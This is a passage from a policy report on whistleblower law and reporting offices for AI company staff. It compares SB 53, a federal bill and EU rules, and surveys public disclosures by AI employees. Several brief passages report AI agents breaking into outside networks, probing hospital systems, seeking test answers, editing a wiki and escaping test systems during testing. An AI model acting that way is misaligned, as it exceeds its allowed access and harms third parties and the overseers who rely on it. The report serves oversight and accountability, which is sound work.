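They would also delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". As they read the bill, an employee would have to establish both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, so a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This may be slightly overstated, because the bill also protects someone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct meets the definition, and an employee might therefore not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But a company's lawyers would certainly dispute this, and "failure to appropriately respond" has no settled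 meaning in federal whistleblower law.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

AI companies commonly ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and some have asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company. Such agreements can deter people from speaking even when no court would enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that broad agreements discourage reports because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

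Company shares make the threat more serious. Much of the pay at leading developers comes in shares that staff can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. One OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the federal legislation that expressly defines taking back someone's shares as retaliation.

SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill on this point, at least for covered employees, because it bars frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent protected disclosures. The federal bill would make such a contract unenforceable against someone who had already spoken, and would stop companies from forcing the dispute into private arbitration first. It would do less for someone still deciding whether to speak. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the Securities and Exchange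 Commission's Rule 21F-17, which makes it an offence to impose a silencing agreement whether or not anyone stays silent because of it. The Commission brought a record number of cases under this rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. The EU directive also prevents employees from signing away their rights.

Under trade secret law, a company can sue over a disclosure even without a contract. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. But it may not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, or who writes to the AI Office in Brussels or to a UN panel, since neither is an American authority.

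California's section 1102.5 also makes an exception for employers' actions against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. An engineer would therefore be wise to consult a lawyer before reporting, and to describe what the agents did and when without attaching model code or training details. SB 53's section on covered employees has no such exception, but it does not expressly protect them from a trade secrets lawsuit either.

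The EU rules are simpler. A disclosure is lawful, even if it contains a trade secret, when the person making it meets the directive's conditions and has reasonable grounds to think it is necessary to reveal a breach. They may still be liable if they committed a crime to get the information, such as breaking into a computer.

### Five invented cases

Suppose a large frontier developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and a subsidiary in Dublin. During an internal test, its AI agents get into another company's network. Managers let the test continue and do not report it to any authority. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small, but the developer promised in its published framework to stop any such test, so it has violated SB 53.

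The hard case is the same except that the framework contains no such promise and the company has broken no law. In both versions, five people know what happened and believe the agents could do much worse next time. The last column of the table shows how the federal bill would treat the hard case.

| Person | Company broke its framework | Company broke no law | Federal bill, hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
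| Safety tester, San Francisco | Protected | Protected only if the feared harm is catastrophic | Protected if the company's response looks inadequate |
| Infrastructure engineer, same office | Protected | Probably not protected | Same as the tester |
| Contractor outside the US and EU | Probably not protected | Not protected | Covered on paper, but reach abroad is doubtful |
| Employee in Dublin | Protected under Irish law | Probably protected under Irish law | Reach abroad is doubtful |
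| Outside evaluator in the San Francisco office | Protected from their own employer, not from the developer | Not protected | Protected only if the developer pays for the work |

The safety tester is clearly a covered employee. In the hard case, they need reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The tester has a fair argument for this if the logs show agents probing hospital networks, but a much weaker one if the logs show agents looking for test answers. They should go to the attorney general, because Cal OES is not on SB 53's list of recipients and there is no violation to report to it under the general law.

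The infrastructure engineer maintains the software store that the agents misused, and may understand the incident better than anyone. If the company has broken its framework, section 1102.5 protects the engineer's report to Cal OES or the attorney general. If it has not, the engineer's best hope is a court that reads "covered employee" broadly. The engineer could also tell the safety tester, who could then report the danger. SB 53 might not protect the engineer for telling the tester, but doing so is less likely to provoke the company than reporting to the state.

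The contractor reviews transcripts of the agents' work from a country outside both the US and the EU. Californian whistleblower law covers only employees whose contracts fall under Californian law. Greenberg Traurig notes that the state defines "employee" broadly, so a contractor who worked full-time for the company in California might have a case, but one working abroad probably would not. The federal bill includes contractors but doesn't mention work overseas, and American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the US. A contract with the Dublin subsidiary might bring the contractor under Irish law instead.

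The employee in Dublin has the best position of the five. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act goes beyond the directive's minimum and covers breaches of legal obligations, including those under another country's law, so a breach of SB 53 in San Francisco would count. It also covers a danger to any individual's health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties. The employee would still need to show why a break-in at another company could pose such a danger. For the hard case, an Irish authority seems a safer recipient than the AI Office, because the directive protects reports to EU bodies only when they concern EU law. In a member state that adopted only the directive's minimum, the employee would have to present the danger as a breach of the AI Act, for example as a failure to mitigate systemic risk.

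The outside evaluator works for a nonprofit that tests the developer's models under an unpaid agreement. If the evaluator reports the broken framework promise to Cal OES, section 1102.5 should stop the nonprofit from firing them. But the section does not bind the developer, which is not their employer and can end their access or the nonprofit's. The federal bill has the same gap, since it defines an employer as someone who pays for the work. Under the EU directive, a paid testing contract would probably be enough to protect the evaluator, and cancelling a contract early counts as retaliation. In San Francisco the nonprofit would need to negotiate that protection itself, with a clause that bars the developer from withdrawing access because an evaluator has gone to a public authority.

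## What AI company employees have disclosed and what followed

Most AI company employees who have spoken out have done so through newspapers, open letters or posts on X, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures made in any of these ways. Their disclosures fall into three kinds: warnings or opinions about where the technology is heading, facts about a company's conduct, and technical evidence about a model, such as test results or logs. Employees have given the public many warnings, a fair number of facts about conduct and almost no technical evidence, which a panel would need to show that a model has a dangerous capability.

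### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In a later interview, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that before he was fired he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. He said he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. His account made the incident public, but outsiders seem to have only his description of the memo.

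Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term dangers from advanced AI, left the company in May 2024. He wrote that it should put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparedness. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the company also said it would accept later release dates if it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Leike's criticism was a well-informed opinion about priorities, but it gave outsiders little to check.

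The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which Vox reported that same month, led to the clearest success among the cases here. The allegation was much easier to check because it was about the wording of a contract, which other former employees could compare with their own papers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI or give up nearly $2 million in vested shares. He refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, so he probably kept the shares.

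In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, they complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They also asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An AI risk panel could be such an organisation. The signatories revealed no test results or incidents. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own board members.

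In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He thought people had given up individually. He produced no documents, but a regulator could test a claim like this by asking for staff lists.

Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI that October, complained that the company had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. He left on good enough terms that chief executive Sam Altman commented on a draft of his farewell post. Brundage hoped to be more persuasive from a nonprofit, since warnings about AI are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

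### The departures of early 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February that she had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

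The timing fits retaliation but doesn't rule out the company's explanation, and outsiders have no documents that would settle the question. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this, which discourages other staff from speaking. The new information was that a senior safety employee had opposed the launch, which is a fact about how OpenAI makes decisions. Whatever the reason, she lost her job around the time she objected.

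The other two cases KFGO reported from the same week were expressions of concern. A researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI resigned over its advertising plans for ChatGPT and wrote in *The New York Times* that the adverts could manipulate users. An engineer posted about feeling an "existential threat" from AI.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no example that a regulator could follow up. Anthropic thanked him for his research and told CNN (2026) that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

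### The resignations and the employees' letter of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September got far more attention than any earlier one. In a post on X that had more than 115 million views by the next day, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives phrase this carefully in public but express fear in private. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he argued that he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. That answers the suspicion of hype Brundage had complained about, though giving up money can only show that Coxon was sincere, not that he was right.

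Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Coxon also criticised the conduct of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are caught in a race. These remarks describe attitudes, which a panel could investigate only by interviewing the staff.

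Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says he is joining METR because the public cannot see what happens at the frontier of AI development. He warns that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing, and he wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach partly through luck. He knew the company's safety work, but he offers no new facts about its models. His central warning was not new either, since, as he observes, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already called extinction risk a global priority.

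*More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research after raising similar concerns. In early October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026) reproduces a press report on it. Robinson wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurried from launch to launch, and that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup against human error. He gave the example of agents going rogue in testing, which was already public.

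Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a letter calling for slower development. This is probably the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which 394 OpenAI employees signed. A company would find it hard to punish that many people, and their concern is hard to dismiss as a few individuals' grievance, but a petition can establish only what its signatories think.

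The warnings nevertheless had a quick political effect. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Amid the warnings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to bring in third-party evaluators, and Altman endorsed his plan. Newspapers were reporting new agent incidents in the same weeks, so the resignations can't be the whole explanation. But they seem to have influenced politicians more than Kokotajlo's staff numbers did, although the numbers were much easier to verify.

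### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

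*The Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October that the three safety researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which it did not name, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

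On 8 October the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Their individual cases differ:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. The company's head of safety said it no longer trusted him, and a security guard walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
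- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He says that he had senior support, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI told him, by his account, that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations.
- **Wang** says that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting work. She had asked the IT department to remove it, which it did not do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

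In the letter, the three also deny rumours that they leaked material for a 1 September article in *The Information* about OpenAI's Astra model and that they told the press about their own dismissals. They also mention an allegation about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It still gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

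The researchers acknowledge that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with outsiders as part of their work, that Balesni shared edited material, and that Wang opened an email not meant for her. Their disagreement with OpenAI is mostly about what the rules were. OpenAI refers to established procedures, whereas the letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with policies "being developed in real time". Dated copies of those policies and the messages in question would probably settle the matter, but neither side had published them by mid-October.

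Until someone does, outsiders can't say that OpenAI fired the researchers for raising safety concerns. They also can't accept its denial with much confidence, because the company both wrote the rules and decided that the three had broken them. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can find a real breach and still punish it severely because of who received the information.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) is much harder on OpenAI. It points out that Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea on 12 September. OpenAI's president then signed a White House accord in which developers committed to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, and two days later the company fired the researchers. Koch, Turner and Scorah are not neutral, since they support AI whistleblowers professionally,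 but the sequence of events doesn't depend on their opinion. It also shows that the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", is weak because developers can sign it and still control which employees speak to the auditor.

### What the dismissals mean for outside evaluators

An evaluator with permission to examine a company's records still needs someone inside to explain them. A staff contact can say which logs exist, what an internal label means and whether a set of transcripts is incomplete. The METR and Redwood investigators had to fill gaps in their data, and without a willing contact they might not have known what to ask for.

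If staff believe that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they have reason to answer only the exact questions they are asked and to send anything awkward to the legal department first. METR would then learn less from the same formal access, and it would struggle to tell whether a contact had nothing to add or was afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI's reasons were good, because its staff don't know them. Korbak and colleagues similarly say that everyone at the company must now guess what is allowed. They also fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what outside auditors can see.

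Evaluators can't do much to protect their contacts, and no law discussed so far clearly protects a private conversation with METR. Before they start, evaluators can ask for a written agreement that names several contacts, lists what staff may discuss without approval, and requires the company to tell the evaluator when it removes a contact. A shared record of conversations would protect both the employee and the company if they later disagreed about what the employee had said. Direct access to documents would help more, because the evaluator would depend less on any one person.

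The company also has legitimate interests. Evaluators see information that competitors or hackers would want, and a developer that couldn't penalize careless sharing would probably give fewer outsiders access. Clear rules would help both evaluators and the company, and Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to publish some.

### Disclosures to public authorities

Few insiders are known to have taken their concerns to a public authority. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. Like the earlier dispute over exit agreements, this complaint was about the company's conduct.

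In April 2025, former OpenAI employees joined Nobel laureates, law professors and civil society groups in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit structure. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* explains that OpenAI operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware. The signatories argued that the change would subvert OpenAI's charitable purpose. One of them, Nisan Stiennon, said OpenAI might one day build technology that "could get us all killed", according to NBC DFW. The letter reached officials with power to act, but it was a public argument about corporate control and contained no confidential evidence about a model.

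The New York City Council invited insiders to a hearing on 5 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Coxon and Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, confirmed that they would testify, and that a person familiar with the plans expected Kokotajlo to testify too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives after the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that the Council could subpoena them. With insiders and companies both present, council members could question a company directly about an insider's claim. Menin has also proposed giving whistleblowers a share of any fines that result from their reports.

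Confidential disclosures would not appear in this record. When an employee writes to California's attorney general or the AI Office and stays anonymous, there is no news story, and officials may be unable to confirm that a report exists. The public cases therefore overrepresent people who had already resigned or lost their jobs. They show what employees have been willing to say openly, and staff with the most sensitive evidence have the strongest reasons not to go public.

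### Which disclosures could show a dangerous capability

The table sorts the public cases by the main information each added. Some could go in two rows. The "Right to Warn" signatories, for example, warned about AI and also described their contracts.

| Kind | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or opinion | Leike; the letter to the attorneys general; the essay on ChatGPT advertising; the OpenAI engineer's post; Sharma; Coxon; Benton; Engels; Robinson; the letter from more than 1,000 employees | 10 |
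| Fact about company conduct | Aschenbrenner's memo; the exit agreements; "Right to Warn"; Kokotajlo's staff numbers; Brundage on publication limits; the dismissed safety executive; the three dismissed researchers | 7 |
| Technical evidence about a model | The article in *The Information* about Astra | 1 |

To show that a model can do something dangerous, a panel would need to know which version someone tested, what task and tools it had, which safeguards were running and what it did. Ideally, the panel would also have the transcripts. None of the warnings includes this information, however senior the speaker. Facts about conduct are more useful because a panel can use them to decide what to ask. After learning that a safety team had been halved, for example, it might ask who now reviews test results, but the answer would not establish what a model can do.

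The one technical case is also doubtful. *The Information* reported security concerns about a technique behind Astra, and Korbak and colleagues describe the story as a leak about "supposed" new architectures that are harder to monitor. Its source is unknown and may not have been an employee. The underlying concern has some support. Koch notes that OpenAI's own documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor, and according to the dismissed researchers' letter, Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in models of this class.

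Even if the article was correct in every detail, it was about how well people can supervise a model, not whether the model can break into a network or help someone make a weapon. No public disclosure by an employee acting without the company's approval has yet given a panel evidence of such a dangerous capability.

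## Setting up an office to receive reports and disclosures

Two public offices already have channels for receiving AI whistleblower disclosures or incident reports. The EU AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025, and California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the portal for incident reports under SB 53. Neither has much of a public record yet, so most of the evidence on how to design such an office comes from other industries.

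In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examine nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compare seven institutional choices and discuss when each option fits. The table lists senders and recipients in separate rows, though Wei and Heim treat them as one choice.

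| Choice | One option, and when it fits | The other option, and when it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, when the office needs candid accounts of errors | Accountability, when someone must answer for harm |
| Recipient | A non-regulator, when senders fear punishment | A regulator, when a report may call for enforcement |
| Senders | One group, when it holds nearly all the information | Several groups, when the information is scattered |
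| Type of incident | Separate channels, when details of a security flaw could help attackers | One channel, when safety, security and rights problems overlap |
| Stage of danger | Actual harm, for compulsory reports | Near misses and hazards, for learning |
| Obligation | Compulsory, for severe harm | Voluntary, for events that no single company knows about |
| Identity | Anonymous, for individuals who fear reprisals | Named, for companies with a legal duty |
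| Follow-up | Sharing lessons, when other companies face the same hazard | Audit or penalty, when one company must change |

Wei and Heim did not assess whether incident reporting is worth its cost, and they left whistleblowing aside.

### What 30 whistleblower cases show

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields, mostly from interviews and newspaper reports. They give a range where some answers were missing, so "57–67 per cent" means that at least 17 of the 30 cases fit the description and at most 20 could.

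- At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they accused.
- At least 87 per cent had a moral motive, and at least 33 per cent had a grudge.
- 57–67 per cent suffered retaliation, and 20–30 per cent lost their jobs unfairly.
- Half first reported the problem outside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent had gone outside by their final report.
- At least 43 per cent had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act.

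People who gave up or stayed silent rarely appear on lists of known whistleblowing cases, so a sample drawn from such lists cannot show how often whistleblowing works or how those people differed from the ones who spoke up. The retaliation rate is also uncertain, because being fired may have helped make some cases famous. Only 13 per cent sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to the lists, since anonymous whistleblowers seldom become well known. They are more confident that moral reasons came first among motives, because a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found the same.

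### Learning or enforcement

An office that collects reports to learn from mistakes needs companies to admit them, including ones that hurt nobody. Mansouri and colleagues, whom Wei and Heim cite, found that 82 per cent of the safety incidents reported in a hospital study caused no harm. Few systems also manage to gather evidence for enforcing the law against a company, since a company is unlikely to volunteer an error to an agency that might fine it.

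The standard model for collecting reports to learn from them is America's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1975, aviation workers have sent it more than two million reports. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also with NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

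Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be easier to recruit than railways. Developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and AI companies have almost no unions, which help run some aviation schemes. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an AI scheme would need far fewer participants.

Mandatory reporting covers companies that would not report voluntarily. Kesari, also cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 per cent.

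The AI Office is an enforcement body, but Cal OES is harder to classify. A California Assembly committee wrote that the office's reporting mechanism should ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", which is closer to emergency response than to either goal. Although Cal OES cannot fine developers, the attorney general can sue them, so companies have little of the reassurance that NASA gives pilots.

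A learning scheme is failing if participants leave because their reports seem to lead to nothing. An enforcement office should worry if companies stop reporting after the first penalty while journalists keep finding incidents. An office that wants information for both learning and enforcement would do better to run two channels, with a published rule on what may pass between them.

### Who may report

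A reporting channel open to only one group is easier to staff, and the office can design its questions for that group, but opening the channel to other groups catches events that the main group misses. Dolbeer, whose work Wei and Heim discuss, estimated that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with American commercial aircraft reached the regulator's database. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added detail to another 7 per cent.

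The AI Office has three routes for reports, but some people with relevant evidence cannot submit it through any of them. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The second route is for companies that build products on another company's model. The third, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, is open to the public but does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to report serious incidents.

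The teacher whose chemistry wiki the agents edited probably couldn't use the first two routes. The third would not accept a complaint that the developer had failed to report the incident. The teacher could still write the AI Office a letter, but would get no reference number and have no secure inbox to use.

Outside evaluators who work on a developer's premises are another possible source of reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these evaluators take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body when other mechanisms have failed. Before an assessment starts, an office could agree with evaluators and developers on how to report such concerns, so that nobody has to interpret a confidentiality clause during an emergency.

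More routes also make it easier to send a report to the wrong place. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this by taking many kinds of reports and forwarding each to the right agency. An AI office should probably do the same if it hears from only one kind of sender or keeps telling people to apply elsewhere.

### Names and replies

If senders give their names, the office can contact them with questions, check that they had access to the facts, and notice when several reports come from the same person. Wei and Heim warn that anonymous reports may be less reliable and harder to investigate. There is little reason to let a company file a compulsory report anonymously. For employees, though, fear of being identified is a main reason not to report, and it can persist even when the system is anonymous. As with SB 53's internal channels, the facts in a report may be enough to identify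 the sender.

Beri and Baker recommend accepting anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, with strong protection for the sender's identity. They also want officials to proactively enforce a ban on retaliation, and they want witness protection for people threatened with violence. Four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied received death threats.

Anonymity is much less of an obstacle if the office can write back. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox where anonymous senders can add documents, follow the progress of their report and answer questions. According to Pingen, they receive confirmation within seven working days, a decision within 14 on whether the AI Office is competent, and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Three months is longer than the time between the first note on OpenAI's agent message board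 and the breach of Hugging Face, so an office also needs a faster process for dangers that are still developing.

Some people will want to know whether they have anything to report. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes an anonymous insider who wanted to "feel certain that sharing information through it is both authorized and appropriate". Beri and Baker suggest a body to advise such people, partly because many whistleblowers are under severe stress when they decide what to do. An office may later have to judge a case on which it has advised, so the advisers should probably work separately from the investigators.

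The easiest figure to watch is the share of anonymous conversations that end after the office's first question. If that share is high, the office may be asking for too much or asking too late.

### Who reads the material

Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, but a very small team may not understand a technical allegation. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers and advised on the tool's policies, reported that three dedicated staff receive all the messages. They have a fairly small group to ask for technical help, since the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

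A popular reporting channel can strain the staff who review its tips. Beri and Baker report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and that critics put the team reviewing them at 30 to 50 people, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. AI offices will get far fewer tips, but one allegation about an agent's behaviour could take weeks to understand.

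Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* argues that a reporting channel needs enough staff who understand the technical issues. People with that expertise often move between government, research and AI developers. Among the contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES, a colleague has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Staff who read reports and disclosures should declare such ties, and nobody should handle one about a former employer.

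Managers can track the age of the oldest message that no specialist has read, because the average reply time can be short even when a difficult and important message has waited a long time. This will matter more in California if legislators adopt the recommendation, announced by the Governor in November, to expand incident reporting.

### Liability and trade secrets

Companies and individuals often say they don't report incidents partly because they fear liability. Harper and Helmreich, whose survey Wei and Heim cite, found that 72 per cent of physicians would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But if the office promises too much protection, a company could escape responsibility by confessing first. A sensible compromise is to bar courts from using the report itself while leaving the company's logs and emails available as evidence.

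Vague reporting duties and weak promises about how reports will be used both affect what companies write down. When the US road safety regulator's requirements were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers, and one later recalled vehicles for the fault it had disputed. Companies may also keep fewer records if they expect their reports to be used in a lawsuit. An office should therefore be suspicious if reports become shorter and more lawyerly, or if developers increasingly respond to follow-up questions by saying they kept no log.

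According to Counsel Stack, California officials must weigh trade secrets before passing on incident reports or employees' disclosures, and the yearly summary must omit trade secrets. AIWI reports that the AI Office requires a whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

Confidentiality can be harder to maintain once an office opens a case. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the rules for companies that complain about a model supplier. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the accused company can read the file to defend itself. Those rules apply to named complainants, not to the whistleblower tool, but any office should work out what it would have to show an accused company before it promises secrecy to a sender.

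### Rewards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their tips, and its programme recovered more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker recommend a similar or higher share for AI whistleblowers, who may be giving up very lucrative careers. They add that penalties must exceed what a company gains by breaking the law, and that a reward must stay below the penalty because otherwise the company and the whistleblower could stage a violation and split the profit.

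Their own cases provide little evidence on whether rewards work. Financial motives appeared in 27 per cent of the cases, but only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Wallmeier's review of experiments provides better evidence, and it found that rewards increase reporting. The experiments conflict on whether rewards also weaken moral motives.

Beri and Baker argue that false tips distort companies' behaviour only when they lead to a penalty. This seems to dismiss the worry about false tips too quickly, because someone still has to read the rest, and Beri and Baker themselves want an AI office to be better staffed than the SEC's.

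Whether a reward would make up for what a whistleblower risks losing depends heavily on the size of the fine. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a reward of 10 to 30 per cent would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk. The same percentage of a €15 million fine under the AI Act would be €1.5 million to €4.5 million, but AIWI notes that the AI Office pays no rewards.

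Rewards tied to fines have a further drawback for an office that informs a risk panel, because a danger that breaks no law produces no fine and therefore no reward. Paying for tips would draw attention to violations, which may not be where the greatest dangers are. Other signs that rewards are working badly would be many tips copied from news stories, or employees waiting for a violation to grow before reporting it.

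### The two working channels compared

| | AI Office's whistleblower tool | Cal OES's portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People with a professional connection to a developer | Developers and the public |
| What it accepts | Suspected breaches of the AI Act and other practices that could endanger rights, health or public trust | Critical safety incidents and large developers' summaries of internal risk |
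| Anonymity | Yes | Confidential submission, but no express promise of anonymity |
| Reply to the sender | Within 7 working days, then at set stages | No deadline in the statute |
| Review | Dedicated staff receive every message | Compulsory for developers' reports, optional for the public's |
| Publication | No regular public report in the Commission's description | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |

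Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and the public to file reports in confidence. The law, SB 53, requires only four short items and gives the sender no right to a reply, whereas the AI Office's tool allows a conversation with the sender. Blueprint for Free Speech says SB 53 falls short of the European standard. This is a little unfair as a judgement on Cal OES alone, because SB 53 directs safety staff to the attorney general instead.

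California does better on publication, although the state's list of agency reports shows no filing yet. Cal OES's first summary may be almost empty because few events meet the definition. If it covers only one or two events, Cal OES will also find it hard to describe them usefully without revealing the developer.

### From an anonymous message to a checkable claim

Suppose the AI Office receives this message through its reporting tool: "Agents keep getting out of the test system and managers are hiding it." An investigator could not check either claim, because the sender has given no model, date or record. The sender may have seen agents get out, but probably inferred that managers are hiding it.

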